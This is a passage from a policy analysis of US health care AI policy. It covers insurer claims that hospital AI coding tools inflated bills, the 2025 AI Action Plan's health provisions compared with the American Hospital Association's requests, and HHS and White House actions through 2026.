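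Insurers also complain that hospitals use AI to charge more. An insurer usually pays for a hospital stay according to a category based on the patient's diagnoses, and a second diagnosis can move the stay into a more expensive one. AI can search notes and laboratory results for diagnoses that a human coder might miss.

On 24 September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more intense coding had cost its member companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026) reported in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, hospitals recorded partial intestinal blockages 55% more often by the end of 2025 than in early 2023. They also recorded anemia more often, but blood transfusions, a common treatment for it, did not increase.

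In March, the association had published a more detailed study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), which examined claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share receiving transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rate rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. One Blue Cross plan audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth in complex coding and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for this anemia.

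Better record-keeping could explain part of the increase. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. But they ended well above the others, and the audit, though it covers only one system, suggests some of the new diagnoses were wrong.

The link to AI is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues inferred it from the timing of the increase, surveys of AI adoption, and press releases from hospitals and software companies, without comparing hospitals that used the tools with similar ones that did not. They also cited earlier research, including work by the HHS inspector general, that found hospitals billing for more severe cases before generative AI was available. That independent evidence supports the insurers' suspicion of hospital billing but shows that AI cannot be the only cause. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding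 tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross association conceded there "may be an element of correct coding" in the increase but considered technology-enabled overbilling more likely.

The AHA said the September analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). It published a blog post in reply on 5 October, according to a notice from ASHE, its society for health care engineers. It had already called such claims "unsubstantiated" in August, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), where it argued that AI can make coding more accurate, that patients are getting older, and that hospitals have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code properly. Aging may explain some of the national trend, but it is a poor explanation for why anemia diagnoses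 among maternity patients tripled in three years.

Insurers and hospitals both have a lot of money at stake. UnitedHealth Group expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare expected savings of about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. The AHA's request would require a clinician's review before an insurer could issue a denial based on its software. In October, the AHA did not propose a similar check on hospital software that adds a diagnosis to a bill.

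## How did the Action Plan treat health care, and what followed?

In the Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House described health care as slow to adopt AI and proposed test sites and technical standards to speed adoption. The plan did not address insurers' use of AI, HIPAA or payment for AI tools, all of which the AHA raised in October. Since then, the administration has moved closer to the AHA's view that existing health regulators should oversee medical AI. There is no sign that it has acted on the AHA's requests about insurers or privacy law.

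### What the White House proposed for health care

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) uses the word "healthcare" only three times, although its introduction also promises new drugs and breakthroughs in medicine. The first mention is in the White House's argument that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations. It gave health care as an example and blamed distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and managing risk.

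Deregulation would address only the second of these causes. A hospital that distrusts a tool needs evidence that it works, and cutting rules doesn't provide that evidence. The White House also left out cost, which the AHA stressed in October.

The White House proposed "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" to create a "try-first" culture. Companies and researchers could quickly deploy and test AI tools there, but would have to share their data and results openly. A sandbox is a limited trial in which a regulator supervises a new product under adapted rules. The FDA would help set up the medical ones.

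A sandbox might suit the brain-scan software in the earlier example. A hospital and the manufacturer could test it on new scanners and publish how many bleeds it missed, which would help other hospitals decide whether to buy it. But the scans belong to patients, and the White House did not explain how open sharing would work under HIPAA.

The second mention of health care is a proposal under which NIST would bring together public, private and academic groups to develop national standards for AI in particular sectors, including health care, and to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". For a tool that writes up doctors' notes, that could mean measuring whether doctors save time after correcting its mistakes. The third is a proposal for the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to fund real-world test sites, some of them in health care delivery.

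The White House gave no task to CMS or to HHS as a whole. The only health agencies it named were the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, which would help plan a program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. CMS's absence helps explain why the plan doesn't cover Medicare payment or Medicare Advantage.

Other passages would affect hospitals without naming them. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), proposes a center where operators of critical infrastructure, including health care, would share information about AI security threats. The White House acknowledged that many of these operators have little money. It also wanted AI in safety-critical uses to detect "performance shifts", which resembles the monitoring for drift that the AHA later discussed with the FDA, but it did not propose a specific duty for medical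 AI. The plan would require institutions with federal research funding, including many teaching hospitals, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

### State AI laws

The White House wanted to discourage strict state AI laws, mainly through funding. Federal agencies with discretionary money for AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own work.

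The plan is more limited than MedCity News (2025) suggested in describing it as aiming to repeal state and local rules. The White House cannot repeal a state law, and it wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent" or "burdensome", so a state could not easily tell which of its laws put federal AI funding at risk. A hospital seeking a federal AI grant might be denied one because of a state law it had no part in writing. Ordinary Medicare payments are not discretionary AI funding, so most of a hospital's federal income would not be at risk.

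The AHA's complaint about state law is different because it concerns health privacy laws, many of which are unrelated to AI.

### The plan and the AHA's requests

The table compares the plan with what the AHA asked for in its October letter.

| AHA request, 27 October 2025 | Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove federal rules that slow AI | Agencies would identify, revise or repeal such rules | Matched in principle |
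| Use existing health care rules instead of separate AI frameworks | Regulators would explore using AI evaluations when they apply existing law | Partly matched |
| Voluntary standards for testing AI before and after deployment | NIST would lead work on national standards, with no specific mention of testing after deployment | Partly matched |
| Voluntary cybersecurity practices for hospitals | Guidance and shared threat information, but nothing on the HIPAA security proposal | Partly matched |
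| Let HIPAA override stricter state privacy laws | Pressure on state AI laws only | Absent |
| Treat addiction treatment records like other health records | Nothing | Absent |
| Clinician review of insurers' denials | Nothing | Absent |
| HIPAA-level duties for AI vendors that hold patient data | Nothing | Absent |
| Better payment for AI tools | Nothing | Absent |
| Rural broadband and help for patients with digital tools | AI training for workers, but not for patients | Absent |

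None of the AHA's requests directly contradicted the plan. The requests and the plan overlap mostly in their general aims, and the plan contains nothing that corresponds to the AHA's requests to change particular laws and rules.

The matches do not show that the AHA influenced the plan, because the AHA wrote its letter three months after the plan came out and could have drawn on it. An AHA submission from March would be better evidence, but it might still prove little. For example, if the AHA had suggested then that NIST lead work on AI standards, the plan would match that suggestion. But NIST is the federal standards agency and an obvious choice, and others among the 10,000 commenters may have made the same suggestion. Unusual wording or an unusual proposal that appeared in both the March submission and the plan would be stronger evidence.

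### How hospitals and doctors reacted

The AHA (2025) published a short news item on the day the plan came out. It highlighted the health care standards and the test sites from more than 90 recommendations, without praising or criticizing any of them. It didn't mention that the AHA had advised the White House on the plan, though a lobby might have wanted its members to know that.

Hospital technology chiefs said more about the plan. In *Hospital CIOs react to White House's AI plan*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Zafar Chaudry of Seattle Children's called the plan "a powerful endorsement and catalyst" for the hospital's work on AI. Darrell Bodnar of North Country Health, in rural New Hampshire, called AI "a lifeline" for health systems that are short of staff. Omer Awan of Fred Hutch Cancer Center expected innovation in diagnostics, decision support and administration, but said hospitals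 would need to build up their own expertise and governance.

Mark Combs of Sheppard Pratt, a Baltimore mental health provider, was "equally concerned about accelerated adoption without adequate regulation" and wanted someone to check tools for bias, privacy and clinical effectiveness, especially in mental health. Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana warned that not everyone in the public is comfortable with AI. A trade publication chose which five executives to quote, so their comments don't show how common each view was among hospitals.

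In a more detailed response, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2025) said it was encouraged by the plan and supported national standards as long as physicians have a real part in writing them. But it wanted the "try-first" approach "reserved for testing environments only", because the risks to patients in ordinary care are too great. The White House had proposed test environments but had also called for a try-first culture across American industry, so the AMA had reason to ask for clarification.

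The AMA also wanted limits on physicians' liability for AI errors because, it said, that liability makes doctors hesitate to use the technology. The plan does not address medical liability. The AMA warned that open data could compromise patients' privacy without strong safeguards for consent and for removing identities. It saw a role for states in overseeing AI and dealing with regional concerns, while the White House mostly treated state rules as a potential obstacle.

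The AMA's sharpest criticism was that the White House wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The AMA agreed that AI should be free from ideological bias, but warned that these deletions could limit efforts to address discrimination. A tool that misses disease more often in one ethnic group is inaccurate for that group, and a hospital can find this out only by comparing results between groups.

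Companies that serve hospitals were also supportive. Healthcare Dive reported that Premier, which negotiates purchases for hospitals, thought the plan would move health care toward trustworthy AI. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, repeated its call for a uniform, risk-based federal model and said that differing state mandates could slow adoption. MedCity News reported that other health AI leaders noticed the plan had little on AI safety, patient consent or the role of health regulators.

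### The September request

The plan's first listed action was for OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. OSTP did so two months later in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which quoted that instruction and set a deadline of 27 October for replies. The AHA's October letter was a response to this request, and therefore part of carrying out the plan.

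OSTP took a more moderate tone than the White House had in July. It wrote that AI's benefits cannot come "through complete de-regulation" and that good policy builds public trust. The AHA quoted this passage with approval.

OSTP and the AHA disagreed more than is apparent from the AHA's letter. OSTP was looking for rules based on the assumption that a human does the work, and it gave "mandatory human supervision" as an example of a requirement that may not suit AI. The AHA asked for such a requirement when it sought clinician review of every denial. The AHA did not address this conflict, but the two positions can be reconciled, since OSTP also wanted to preserve the purpose of existing rules, and protecting patients from wrongful denials is a strong reason for human review.

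The request gave the AHA a chance to raise HIPAA and the addiction-record rules, which are both federal, but it did not change either. OSTP said it would not respond to individual submissions.

### HHS asks about clinical AI

HHS published an AI strategy on 4 December 2025, which it described in the Federal Register as "primarily focused on the Department's internal interests". The strategy mostly concerns how HHS itself uses AI, so it did little to address the AHA's requests.

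Later that month, HHS issued a request for information on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It asked about regulation, research and reimbursement, with comments due by 23 February 2026. The question about reimbursement was progress for the AHA, because the White House had ignored payment in the plan. HHS also asked how to evaluate tools that are not medical devices, before and after deployment. These include the administrative software and exempt decision support that the AHA had asked the FDA to leave out of its monitoring standards.

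HHS viewed insurers very differently from the AHA. HHS suggested that a payer that bears the financial risk for a person's long-term health has "an inherent incentive" to promote the most valuable treatments. It criticized the traditional practice of paying for each service as slow to cover new technology and prone to waste. Medicare Advantage plans bear this kind of risk, but the AHA accuses them of denying necessary care.

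An insurer gains from preventing an expensive illness if it expects to cover the patient for decades, but it may gain more from denying treatment now if it expects the patient to switch plans next year. HHS qualified its argument with "hypothetically" and specified long-term risk, so the argument is weakest for insurers whose customers change plans often. HHS did not ask specifically about prior authorization or denials in any of its ten numbered questions.

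### The AHA's February reply

The AHA replied on the last day. The letter largely repeated the October requests, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but it went further on three points.

In October the AHA had asked HHS to make the proposed HIPAA security requirements voluntary, but now it asked HHS to withdraw them. In addition to clinician review, it called for more transparency about how insurers' algorithms work in coverage decisions.

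The third change concerned Medicare's payments, which the AHA said do not fully cover the costs of AI, including software, data storage, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance and the time clinicians spend validating tools. In a column about the reply, the AHA added that payment for AI "should not come at the expense of other medical services".

Medicare generally sets rates for physicians and outpatient care within a fixed budget. If it started paying $50 million a year for AI analysis of scans, it would normally have to cut other payments by about the same amount. A hospital that uses little AI could then lose money. The AHA's condition would protect such hospitals, but it would raise total spending unless AI produced savings elsewhere.

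### The White House's advice to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework for AI. It advised Congress to rely on existing regulators for AI in particular sectors and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, according to a news item on the website of AONL, the AHA's affiliate for nurse leaders. This was the closest the White House had come to the AHA's position that health regulators should oversee health AI. The framework also repeated the July 2025 proposal for sandboxes.

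The White House went further on state laws than it had in the plan. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose an undue burden, with exceptions for otherwise lawful rules on child safety, data center zoning and states' own purchases of AI. The news item mentions no proposal on state health privacy laws.

Overriding state AI laws could work against the AHA. If a state required a doctor to review every denial that an insurer's software recommends, an insurer could argue that the law unduly burdens AI, and health insurance is not among the exceptions in the news item. Unless Congress protected such laws or passed a national equivalent, the AHA could lose state protections that it has not yet won for all insurers at the federal level.

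### What HHS heard

HHS held a webinar on the responses on 25 June 2026. The Federal Register's page lists 7,330 comments. In the webinar transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), deputy chief AI officer Arman Sharma said that people wanted the department to improve coordination between its agencies, offer practical help with adopting AI, and provide ways to measure whether a clinical tool works well.

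The first item on Sharma's list is close to the AHA's request that agencies synchronize their policies, and the third is close to its support for testing standards. The list did not include limits on insurers, changes to privacy law or duties for AI vendors. HHS also put off discussing payment, though it was one of the three subjects of HHS's own request. *HHS Hosts a "One HHS" Clinical-AI Webinar* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, described the event as mainly an update on HHS's current projects, so the webinar is a poor guide to how many commenters shared the AHA's concerns.

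Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the agency was working on clearer rules, oversight in proportion to risk, and the balance between checks before and after a product goes on sale, Healthcare Dive reported. This was promising for the AHA, which had asked for risk-based monitoring in December 2025, but Abramson could not give details because the FDA was still developing its policy.

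Other remarks in the webinar suggest future disagreements. Mark Atalla, a deputy national coordinator for health IT, noted that the country spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024 and said he wanted AI to add to the care system "in a deflationary way". The AHA wants Medicare to pay more for AI without cutting anything else. These aims are compatible only if AI saves more than it costs and the savings reach the people paying for care.

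Atalla also welcomed the use of AI in "revenue cycle management", which covers coding, billing and collecting payment. Blue Cross plans blame some software of this kind for higher bills, so HHS was encouraging tools whose effect on costs is disputed.

HHS also showed interest in AI that works with less human involvement. Atalla cited a study in which an AI coaching program for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human-led one. Another HHS agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, is developing AI agents to manage cardiovascular care autonomously. In the summary of its October letter, the AHA asked that clinicians be "in the decision loop" for algorithms that may affect access to care or how patients receive it. The letter's detailed recommendation covered only insurers' denials, so it is unclear how much autonomy the AHA would accept in an AI system that treats patients.

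### Binding changes by December 2026

The clearest binding change since the plan is ONC's October 2026 rule ending the model card requirement. The rule fits the White House's aim of removing regulation, but it takes away one of the six existing frameworks the AHA had cited as a reason not to create new ones. The AHA sent ONC recommendations on the proposed rule in February, according to a headline on AONL's site.

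Congress does not appear to have changed how far HIPAA overrides state law, aligned the addiction-record rules with HIPAA or required all insurers to have clinicians review denials. The March framework is advice to Congress and has no legal force. CMS usually finalizes the next year's Medicare rates in November, and it is unclear whether the 2027 rates changed what hospitals receive for using AI.
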